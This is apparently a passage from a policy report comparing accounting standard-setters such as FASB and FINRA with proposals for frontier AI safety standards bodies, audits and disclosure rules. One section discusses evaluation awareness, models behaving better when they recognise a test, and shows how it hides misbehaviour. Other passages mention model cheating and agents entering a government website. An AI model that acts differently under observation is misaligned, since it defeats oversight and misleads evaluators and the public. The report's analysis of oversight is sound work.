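FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, which it examines and can fine or expel. It also licenses the people who sell securities, watches for market manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Like FASB, it is a private non-profit under the SEC's oversight. The firms it regulates are its members, and their fees fund it.

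FASB writes accounting standards and leaves checking and enforcement to auditors and the SEC. The SEC has tighter control over FINRA than over FASB, because it must approve most changes to FINRA's rules before they take effect.

A body like FINRA could test a dangerous model itself and, with enough legal power, stop the developer from releasing it. A body like FASB could only specify how developers must test their models and report the results, and it would need a regulator to make them comply. But a body that both writes the test and approves models has a reason to defend the test if a model it approved causes harm. FASB has less reason to defend a weak standard, because it never approves companies' accounts.

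### Researchers' proposals

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that publishing more audit standards could do harm, because AI changes quickly and the standards may end up inconsistent and ignored. They want a permanent board to develop audit methods and keep them current. Such a board would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which tells auditors how to check accounts, more than it would FASB. Auditors could follow such a board's methods and still have no common rule for scoring a test.

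The AI Disclosures Project, based at the Social Science Research Council, has called for "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", a name modeled on GAAP. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher who helps lead the project, argued in a 2023 essay that regulators should start with the measures companies already use to run their own systems. He pointed out that merchants developed bookkeeping for their own use before anyone required it. Under this approach, disclosure would take little extra work, because companies already have the data. But a measure that helps managers may not help outsiders. A developer might track customer complaints about refusals, because they affect sales, but never measure how often a persistent attacker gets through its safeguards. And if two developers track different things, someone still has to choose which measure to make standard.

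*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes that several private bodies compete to certify AI developers. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies, and developers could choose whether to take part. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of a model.

Competition between certification bodies is useful while nobody knows which tests work best, because the bodies can try different ones. But it also encourages developers to pick the easiest certifier. Suppose one body requires safeguards to withstand 100 attempts by each attacker, and another requires only ten. Two certified developers could then have very different safeguards. The government could withdraw its approval from the laxer body, but it would first have to decide how many attempts are enough,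 which would amount to setting a common criterion.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, focuses on audits and proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the levels to see how much checking supports an auditor's opinion. The levels would not make results comparable, since two developers could both reach the highest level while one counted a model's cheating as failure and the other counted it as success.

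### Hassabis's standards body

The FINRA model gained most of its support in July 2026 from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes an American standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. The industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would have to hire scarce specialists and pay for large amounts of computing power.

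The body would work like this:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks and a score on each. A model that passes those scores counts as a frontier model, and its developer as a frontier lab.
2. Developers voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other fields, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety measures.
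4. Once the procedure has proved reliable, passing it becomes a condition of selling the model in the United States.

Developers would help design the first tests. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret so developers could not tune their models to pass them.

If one body ran the same tests on every developer's models, the results would provide the baseline that most safety claims lack. But Hassabis does not say whether the public would see them. He treats system cards as a good practice to encourage but proposes no rules for their contents. Officials might therefore be able to compare models when outsiders could not, as with the EU's Model Reports.

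He also wants the body to update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. Frequent updates suit a field where models soon master a test, but they make models harder to compare. Suppose one model completes 40% of the tasks in March's test, and a rival completes 45% in June's. The rival appears more capable, but the ranking reverses if the body then runs the first model on June's test and it completes 50%. Each time the body changed a test, it would have to rerun older models, so developers would have to keep those models available.

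*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts the FINRA model as a reasonable starting point but finds much of the design missing. A body that tests frontier models would soon produce national security secrets, which no FINRA examination has ever done. Holding unreleased models from every leading developer would also make it a target for spies. It would need guaranteed access to models, because evaluators today see only what developers let them see. There is also no settled science of testing frontier models, so the body would have to start measuring before there was agreement on how to do it.

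Their main recommendation is to separate three functions and fund each independently: specifying what "safe" and "tested" mean, building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. Developers could pay for the tools, but no money from an AI company should influence the specifications. Companies that fund their own evaluators create the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for the ratings.

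FASB would fail this test because much of its money comes from the companies that follow its standards. But an AI body could not spread its fee across thousands of companies as FASB does, so the case for outside funding is stronger in AI than in accounting. The most likely sources are governments and charities, though either could withdraw its funding.

### Rival plans for a federal role

Three days after Hassabis published his framework, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported that the SEC would oversee the new body. The SEC has explicit statutory power to delegate work to self-regulators and supervise them, but that power concerns securities, so Congress would probably have to extend it to AI.

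Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, preferred a government agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his idea to the Federal Aviation Administration because the agency could block model releases from the start, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026, gave the leading role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office in the Commerce Department. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would also turn the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and stop states from adding their own rules.

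All three executives run companies that the rules would bind. Their proposals concern who should test models and who could stop a release. None of the proposals specifies how a developer must measure or word its own safety claims.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026, that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had begun talks before Amodei publicly called for coordination on September 12, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

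Later in September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed the story but noted that TNW had not verified it.

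SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would decide who is qualified to audit a developer. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that SAFA would define how the developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. This part of the plan is closest to FASB's work. If each developer promises "rigorous testing", readers could at least use a common definition to understand what all of them had promised.

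The working group had not agreed on whether SAFA should also test models. Some members wanted it to because they thought CAISI lacked the resources to test them thoroughly. The reports do not describe any enforcement powers, so SAFA might start with ambitions as broad as FINRA's but little of its authority.

The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the White House reportedly told the companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved. SAFA would therefore start without the official recognition that FASB received in its first year.

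Some of the people under discussion raise questions about independence. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both have expertise that any such body needs, but METR evaluates the developers' models by private agreement, and Christiano helps to govern one of the organisations SAFA would set standards for. FASB requires its voting members to cut such ties before they start, though an adviser has less power than a voting member.

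By early December 2026 there was no public sign that SAFA had launched.

### An accounting-style board

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) makes the most direct case for copying accounting. He begins with the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which he reads as making every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answer to the White House. On that reading, the president could dismiss the head of an AI agency or the official overseeing a FINRA-style body. He says the FINRA-style body in the administration's plan would report to a Treasury official, not to the SEC.

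Instead of an agency, Gadinis proposes a written standard that frontier developers must meet and auditors who verify that each developer has met it. His model is the IASB in the independent form it has had since 2001.

In his view, the developers have already built much of what such a board would need. METR had access to unreleased models from four companies for a month in the spring of 2026. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019 and, after one review, refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But the companies can't provide independent proof that they followed their own procedures.

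He is right that auditors lack a standard to inspect against. But most of the practices he lists are procedures, and an auditor could confirm that a company held every required meeting without learning whether its safeguards work. A board that began by codifying existing practice could also repeat the mistake of the Committee on Accounting Procedure, which often avoided condemning methods that respectable companies already used.

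His argument about political control has a gap too. FASB's standards bind companies because the SEC recognises them, and by his own reading of *Slaughter*, the SEC's commissioners also answer to the president. A private board could keep the president from choosing its members or writing its standards, but the president could still have the SEC withdraw its recognition. An AI board might reduce this risk by seeking recognition from several authorities, such as California, New York and the European Commission. It would then face the same problem as the IASB, whose standards some governments accept only with changes.

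The table sets the main 2026 proposals beside the two financial bodies.

| Body | Who writes the criteria | Who pays | Who recognises it | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | Seven independent members | Listed companies, through a compulsory fee, plus other income such as publications | The SEC | Independent auditors |
| FINRA | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | Member firms | The SEC | FINRA |
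| Hassabis's body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Mostly the industry | The federal government | The body, federal agencies and outside auditors |
| SAFA, as reported | The body | Not reported | Nobody at first | Auditors it considers qualified, and possibly SAFA itself |
| Gadinis's board | Independent full-time members | A separate foundation | Regulators, if it follows the IASB | Independent auditors |

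### Cartels, moats and competition law

Competition law limits what the leading developers, as competitors, may agree among themselves. Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that it could look like "moat digging". He meant that rules could protect existing frontier companies from new competitors.

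Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He does not dispute that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times reports that he objects to who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect.

Rules that look sensible can still favour large developers. If a required series of tests costs $5 million per model, testing one model would take 0.025% of annual revenue for a developer earning $20 billion a year and 10% for one earning $50 million. Large developers could therefore gain an advantage from tests they sincerely support.

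Hassabis partly answers this objection by proposing to exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. But the body would also choose the benchmarks that define the frontier. If the largest developers controlled it, they could set the threshold so that a growing rival had to pay for tests just as it became a threat. Hassabis promises board seats for independent experts and open-source representatives, but they could stop this only if they had enough votes.

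What the competitors would be agreeing on also matters. A rule that every developer must report its number of test attempts does not limit what anyone can build or sell, but an agreement to delay new models does, and it could keep prices up as well as reduce danger. Hassabis's body could do both, because he suggests that it might coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the situation became serious enough. Ferguson and Gomez would have less to object to in a board that only set criteria and whose members had left the companies. Such a board would still have to guard against tests that only the largest companies could afford.

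Government supervision would probably make a joint body easier to defend under competition law, but SAFA would reportedly have none. The three companies would therefore depend on a sceptical regulator choosing not to act against them. Ferguson's agency is already investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and he is also a vice-chair of the White House's AI task force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

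Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubts that coordination is necessary because, he argues, developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. A company does have reason to avoid releasing a model that causes a scandal, but that doesn't give it a reason to measure danger the same way its competitors do. A company also has less to gain from a common method when its own makes it look good.

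Some of the objectors have since accepted common standards in principle. In November 2026 Cohere signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, six other companies, Canada and five other countries. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. That fits Gomez's claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to having them. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

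### Auditors before criteria

Lawmakers and companies have moved faster on arranging outside checks of AI developers than on setting the standards those checks would apply. After California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, Gadinis observed that the state had registered the inspectors and asked what they were inspecting against. Amodei's September plan likewise calls for outside evaluators with permanent access to developers. These evaluators would see far more than METR does today, but they would still need a standard for scoring what they saw.

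In Washington, the problem has been secrecy as well as missing criteria. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system that lets the government examine frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the leading companies at the White House in August to clear up confusion about the rules, but the government kept its rulebook private and smaller developers objected. The government has good reasons to hide the exact questions in a weapons test, but if the scoring rules are secret too, small developers can't prepare for the test and readers can't tell what a pass means.

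The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an outside auditor that checks it independently; and
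- a committee of independent directors that reviews the audits and makes the company fix any problems.

The accord is 308 words long, according to Emirates 24/7's *Silicon Valley AI founders back Trump's self-policing AI safety plan*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law".

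The administration's AI task force formally adopted a charter in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) gives a 120-day deadline for the task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make it due around the start of February 2027. On December 3 the task force met the six companies. They agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

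The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before they finish the standards those auditors need. The standards are also internal, and the White House's statement did not say whether all six companies would use the same ones. Even if they did, the audit would mainly show whether a company's monitoring works as intended. A company with excellent monitoring could pass even if its model were more dangerous than a competitor's.

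American accounting began in a similar order, with the 1917 memorandum on auditing. Starting there had some use, because auditors later brought many inconsistent practices to FASB's attention. AI auditors could do the same for whoever writes the criteria, provided their contracts let them report their findings without the developer's approval. METR needed that approval for its account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

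At least one project aims to produce criteria. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, which will write open specifications that turn international standards and established frameworks into practical conformity tests. Outside assessors could then apply the same specifications to models, infrastructure and applications from different organisations. Appia's success will depend on the standards it starts from. An international standard that requires a developer to "evaluate the risk" does not specify the number of attempts, the tools or the scoring rule. If Appia fills in those details, it will be making the kind of choices that FASB makes in public, with a recorded vote.

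## What the cases share and where AI safety differs

The table compares six arrangements for writing disclosure rules with California's, under which each AI developer writes its own rules. The FASB row covers stock options, and the ISSB row covers climate.

| Case | Source of authority | Funding | Drafters' independence | Time to a first standard | State of measurement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
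| Accounting Principles Board | The profession, if the SEC agreed | The AICPA | Weak: members kept their jobs | About 3 years (investment credit) | Good records, no agreed idea of profit | The SEC, which accepted both methods |
| FASB | Recognition by the SEC | Donations, then a compulsory fee | Strong: full-time members who cut their ties | Over 11 years, and almost 21 to a requirement | Pricing models with uncertain inputs | The SEC |
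| IASB | National and EU law | Mostly voluntary contributions | Strong on paper | Inherited its first standards | Good records, some disputed values | National regulators, unevenly |
| Regulation G | Act of Congress | The SEC's budget | Government officials | Under a year from the Act | GAAP supplies a baseline | The SEC |
| ISSB | National law, where adopted | Same foundation as the IASB | A standing board | About 20 months | A physical unit, many estimates | National regulators, where adopted |
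| EU Code | The AI Act | Run by the AI Office | Independent experts, for one project | About 11 months | No common tests | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | State law | Each developer | None | No common standard | No common tests | The attorney general |

Accounting rules lasted mainly when a public authority backed them. The Accounting Principles Board lost its rule on the investment credit after the SEC also allowed the alternative method, while FASB kept its 2004 rule on stock options because the SEC supported it. But companies usually followed the Committee on Accounting Procedure when it took a clear position, although it had no legal power, and after Enron hundreds of companies chose to expense options before they had to.

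Full-time members and secure funding protected standard-setters from the companies they wrote rules for, but much less from politicians, as the IASB found in 2008. Even with these protections, the largest audit firms were the dominant influence on FASB's agenda from 1982 to 2001, according to *Agenda Setting at the FASB* (Allen 2014). Audit firms were also donating to FASB's parent in those years, but they saw more accounts than anyone else, so the money may not explain their influence.

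Political opposition explains the slow standards better than poor data does. The ISSB wrote its climate standard, S2, in about 20 months, although many companies could only estimate their emissions. FASB took over 11 years to issue its first standard on stock options, even though pricing models for them already existed. The faster standards usually left more choices to companies, such as which emission factors to use under S2 or which tests to run under the EU Code. Regulation G was both quick and precise because GAAP already provided a baseline.

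None of these accounting cases involved a product that could kill thousands of people or recognise that someone was testing it. The question is which of AI's differences a standard-setter could handle by changing how it works.

### Records and a common unit

An AI developer's test score lacks the kind of supporting records that a company's accounts have. Accountants record every transaction twice. If a company buys a machine for $1,000, its books show $1,000 more equipment and $1,000 less cash, and the two sides must balance. The bank and the supplier also have their own records of the payment.

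The AI Disclosures Project wanted a version of GAAP for AI, but its *One Year Later* (2025) reports that the project "didn't get very far initially" because such a new technology lacked a standard language. The project then turned to logs and telemetry, the automatic records that technology companies already keep of how their systems run. If a developer fully logged every attempt in a safety test, an auditor could recalculate the result.

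The auditor would still need to know that the logs were complete. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts at dangerous tasks, and the developer runs the same 200-task test five times. If the attempts are independent, the lowest of the five scores will average about 17%. A developer that kept only that log could publish a genuine result that understates the danger. A standard could require developers to number every run before it starts. An auditor could then check the list against an outside record, such as bills for computing time, although a developer that owns its data centres would have no such bills.

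Accounting also measures everything in money, whereas AI safety has no unit that covers both biological weapons and cyberattacks. But a common unit does not guarantee comparability. The IASB found that companies calculated operating profit in at least nine different ways. A board for AI criteria could choose one measure for each hazard, such as the share of skilled attackers who get a harmful answer. Readers could then compare two models on each hazard, though they would not get an overall ranking.

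### Seven weeks against 21 years

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into an index of language models' capability. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The table shows how many times the lead might change at that pace during an accounting or disclosure project.

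| Step or project | Time | Changes of leader |
|---|---|---|
| FASB's usual minimum comment period for a major change | 60 days | 1 |
| International decision on cloud software, from first analysis | About 4 months | 2 |
| FASB's second draft on stock options to the final standard | Under 9 months | 5 |
| The EU Code, from the call for participants | About 11 months | 7 |
| The ISSB's first standards, from its launch | About 20 months | 12 |
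| FASB's crypto-asset standard, from public consultation | About 2½ years | 18 |
| Stock options, from FASB's agenda to the requirement | Almost 21 years | About 155 |

For crypto-assets, FASB opened the consultation in June 2021 and issued the standard in the last quarter of 2023 (FASB, 2024). Companies may then need time to prepare. According to the Journal of Accountancy, former FASB chairman Russell Golden said that some projects would take many years and that a large change might take effect one to two years after completion. A project can also end with no standard at all. CFO Dive reports that after four years FASB dropped its work on goodwill, the extra amount a buyer pays for a company beyond the value of its identifiable assets.

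The SEC has also worried about this delay. Its chief accountant urged FASB to choose narrower projects so it could finish them before the standards became outdated (Munter, 2023, *Accounting Standard Setting in a Rapidly Evolving Business Environment*).

The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates how quickly the field changes, because Epoch counts any increase as a new lead, even one within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also reports that each new leader now improves on the last by less than before.

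Most reporting rules don't depend on which model leads. GAAP does not need rewriting when a different company becomes the largest, and a rule that developers must state the number of attempts would apply equally to every model in Epoch's index. The tests and the conclusions auditors draw from them will go out of date much sooner than the rules. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

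This suggests that a board should change its reporting rules slowly and let a faster group update the tests. Based on 50 interviews with standards experts, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) similarly recommends that traditional standards bodies handle well-established issues and develop partners for technical questions at the frontier. Its case study was about fairness and bias in language models, so it is only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities.

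Some governments already plan to work this way. The UK's AI Security Institute intends to develop best practice with companies first, which could later inform formal standards (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections and require frontier companies to respond as the standards change. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law.

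### Tests that turn out to be faulty

If a standard requires a particular test, any errors in the test carry over into the results companies disclose. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the set's problems in training. Faulty checks lower scores and seeing problems in training raises them, so a reader could not tell whether an old score was too high or too low. In June Epoch corrected FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them.

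Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI progress is outpacing evaluations generally and that benchmarks face growing questions about reliability. These examples involve tests of coding and mathematics, where an answer is usually right or wrong. Safety tests often need someone to judge whether an answer would help an attacker, which leaves more room for error.

The owner of a test can change a ranking by revising the test, even if the test is sound. The testing firm Artificial Analysis updated its Intelligence Index twice within days in September 2026. After the first update, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and put GPT-6 Astra 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second update added a harder coding test and replaced another test, which left Fable 5.1 and Astra tied and Astra 6 points ahead of Sol. The firm had good reasons for the changes, including keeping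 more questions private.

FASB and the ISSB also revise their standards, which sometimes makes disclosures less comparable. An AI board could reduce this problem by trying out each test before requiring it, as FASB did with stock options, and labeling every score with a version number. It would also have to rerun older models when it replaced a test. If it found a fault, it could publicly withdraw the affected scores.

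Private firms may provide a baseline for some safety claims before any board does. On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one the firm developed to check whether models still refuse under common attacks. The index lets readers compare models on the same basis, but they have to accept the firm's choice of tests.

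### Models that recognise a test

A company's machinery doesn't change when an auditor counts it, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a tendency called evaluation awareness. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Anthropic noticed it in Claude Opus 4.5. In one experimental OpenAI training run reported in 2025, measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

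Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks but never does so in a test it recognises:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model recognises 2% of the tests, it misbehaves in 9.8% of all the tests. If it recognises 20.6%, it misbehaves in 7.9%. The second result makes the model look about a fifth safer, although it would treat real users the same way in both cases. If it recognised 90% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall to 1%.

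Accounting offers a partial answer, because company managers also respond to scrutiny. After the SEC restricted non-GAAP measures, some managers seem to have relabelled ordinary costs as "special items", judging by their companies' later profits. An AI board could similarly require developers to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. That should work for common faults, but the first evidence of a rare and very dangerous fault in real use might be the harm itself.

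The board could also make developers report how often a model recognised that it was being tested. But a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so the reported rate could be too low. Until researchers can detect this recognition reliably, two developers could follow the same procedure and publish figures that are not comparable.

### Outsiders, secrets and a handful of companies

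Financial reports serve investors, who can sell their shares if they dislike what they read, but someone injured in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model or dealt with its developer. Customers won't necessarily protect that person, since they may prefer a more capable model even if it is more dangerous to others.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, most of them American. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risk was uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, officials help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials supervise the auditors.

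Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private auditors could review companies' governance and test models from the outside. The study shows how governments usually respond to such risks, but it did not measure which regimes worked best. A private board could still write the criteria under this arrangement, but it would need more public enforcement than FASB does.

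Someone also has to decide how much risk the public should accept. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats defining acceptable risk and independently verifying safety claims as separate gaps in regulation. FASB sets rules for reporting profit and has never had to decide how much profit a company should make. A technical board for AI could likewise specify how to measure a danger and let elected officials set the limit.

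Some details would help attackers if a developer published them. A milder form of this problem arose in 1935, when some companies wanted to keep their sales secret and the SEC could overrule them. Publishing a sales figure might harm one company, but publishing instructions for a biological weapon could harm anyone, so AI disclosure standards would need to keep some information secret permanently. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish redacted reports and give the full versions to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

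Keeping test questions secret also weakens due process. FASB's critics can read an exposure draft and point out its mistakes, but an AI safety board's critics could not do this with test questions they cannot see. The board would need vetted outside reviewers, including some with no connection to the developers.

Thousands of companies follow FASB's standards, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies. With so few, one company's refusal to disclose leaves a large gap in the comparisons, and almost any rule will look like a decision about a particular developer. The small number would also make it hard for researchers to study the effects of a new standard.

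But a regulator can examine nine companies far more closely than thousands. Stein and colleagues also found more public involvement in concentrated industries. They roughly estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. That would be expensive, but governments already employ staff on that scale for nuclear safety.

### Catastrophes that give little feedback

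Accounting standards get tested often. Companies fail, investors sue, and researchers compare reported profits with later ones. AI safety claims are partly about events that may never have happened before, so readers may learn very little from a long period without a catastrophe.

Suppose ten developers operate for ten years, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that none occurs is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the annual risk is instead one in 100, the chance is still 37%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the risk was one in 1,000 rather than one in 100.

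Regulators can learn from smaller incidents, several of which occurred in 2026. After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, an official review recommended considering compulsory incident reports and exploring protections for people who report near misses, according to Piper Alderman. Such reports can show which safeguards fail and how often, but they are less useful for estimating how often a small failure would grow into a catastrophe.

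Of the disclosure cases, the ISSB offers the best answer for risks that cannot be usefully estimated. It requires a company to describe such effects in words. An AI developer could similarly describe how a catastrophe might happen, including which steps in that sequence it tested and which it could not. Readers would learn more from this than from an invented probability. But they still could not tell which of two developers was more likely to cause a catastrophe, which is the comparison that matters most.

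### Competing standards or a single board

The comparison so far has assumed a single standard-setter, but some accounting scholars question whether standard-setters should have a monopoly. Dye and Sunder (2001), in *Why Not Allow the FASB and IASB Standards to Compete*, set out the arguments for and against letting American companies choose between the two boards' rules. Competition could make standards more efficient and protect standard-setters from interest groups, and a company could tell investors something about itself by choosing the stricter rules. But the boards might compete by weakening their rules, and most readers cannot judge the technical differences.

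*Monopoly versus Competition in Setting Accounting Standards* (Jamal and Sunder, 2014) compares FASB and the IASB with four bodies that set technology standards. It also describes how volunteers competed with the International Telecommunication Union, the official body for telephone standards, and helped bring about free internet video calls. A monopoly standard-setter that resisted change could hold back AI safety testing in the same way.

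Unlike telephone callers, who notice when a call fails and can abandon a bad standard, readers of a system card cannot judge a standard from experience. If two developers report under different standards that their safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, readers cannot tell which standard is weaker until something goes wrong.

Evidence from accounting is mixed. In 2007, experts on a Bloomberg BNA advisory board considered American adoption of international standards "virtually inevitable", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The United States kept its own standards, GAAP, and George Mason University's *Does the world need a 'universal language' of accounting?* (2025) reports that international standards have thrived anyway. One of the researchers argues that independent bodies balance each other's power and leave countries some autonomy.

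But FASB and the IASB mostly compete across borders, and each dominates its own territory. Letting companies within one country choose between standards is more likely to make their accounts less comparable. The CFA Institute's *Optional Use of IFRS and Private Company Standards* (2013) opposed the idea for this reason when the IASB's chairman proposed it for American companies. Canada nominally had two competing bodies from 1981 to 1998, but Richardson's *Regulatory competition in accounting* (2011) describes such cases as rare and says nobody had examined one empirically.

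Competition may also shrink over time. Ramanna and Sletten propose that international standards become more attractive to a country as others adopt them, because dealing with other users of the same standards costs less. If AI standards spread this way, an early set could win out over a better, later one because large developers used it first.

California is moving towards competing standards without having decided to. According to Mondaq, the state's new law requires anyone who registers as an AI auditor to file a written procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two auditors could therefore use different standards to examine the same claim.

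Competition is more useful for inventing tests than for deciding how developers report the results. Several groups could design attacks on a model's safeguards, and their disagreements would help expose weak tests. But if the groups also defined a successful attack differently, readers could not tell whether a difference in results came from the models or the definitions.

### Where the accounting model stops working

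A standard-setter could handle several of the differences between AI and accounting by changing its procedures. Compulsory logs would do some of what double-entry bookkeeping does for accountants. Separate schedules for rules and tests would make it easier to keep up with AI, and public corrections would limit the damage from faulty tests. Vetted reviewers could examine secret material, and a regulator could inspect every large developer directly. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, although developers would probably resist some of it.

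The harm to outsiders changes the model more. Outsiders cannot protect themselves by selling shares, so public authorities would have to decide what risk is acceptable and enforce the rules on their behalf. This differs from accounting, where financial markets help to discipline companies, but the work of writing criteria stays much the same.

The accounting approach does not work for some safety claims because of evaluation awareness and the rarity of catastrophes. No board can make two statements comparable if nobody can establish whether either is true. For now, nobody can establish whether a model will behave safely when it believes no one is testing it, or whether the yearly chance of catastrophe is below a given number. A board could still write useful criteria for narrower claims, such as what a named version of a model did in a specified test, how many attempts attackers had and how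 often they succeeded. It should also prohibit developers from presenting those results as proof of the broader claims.
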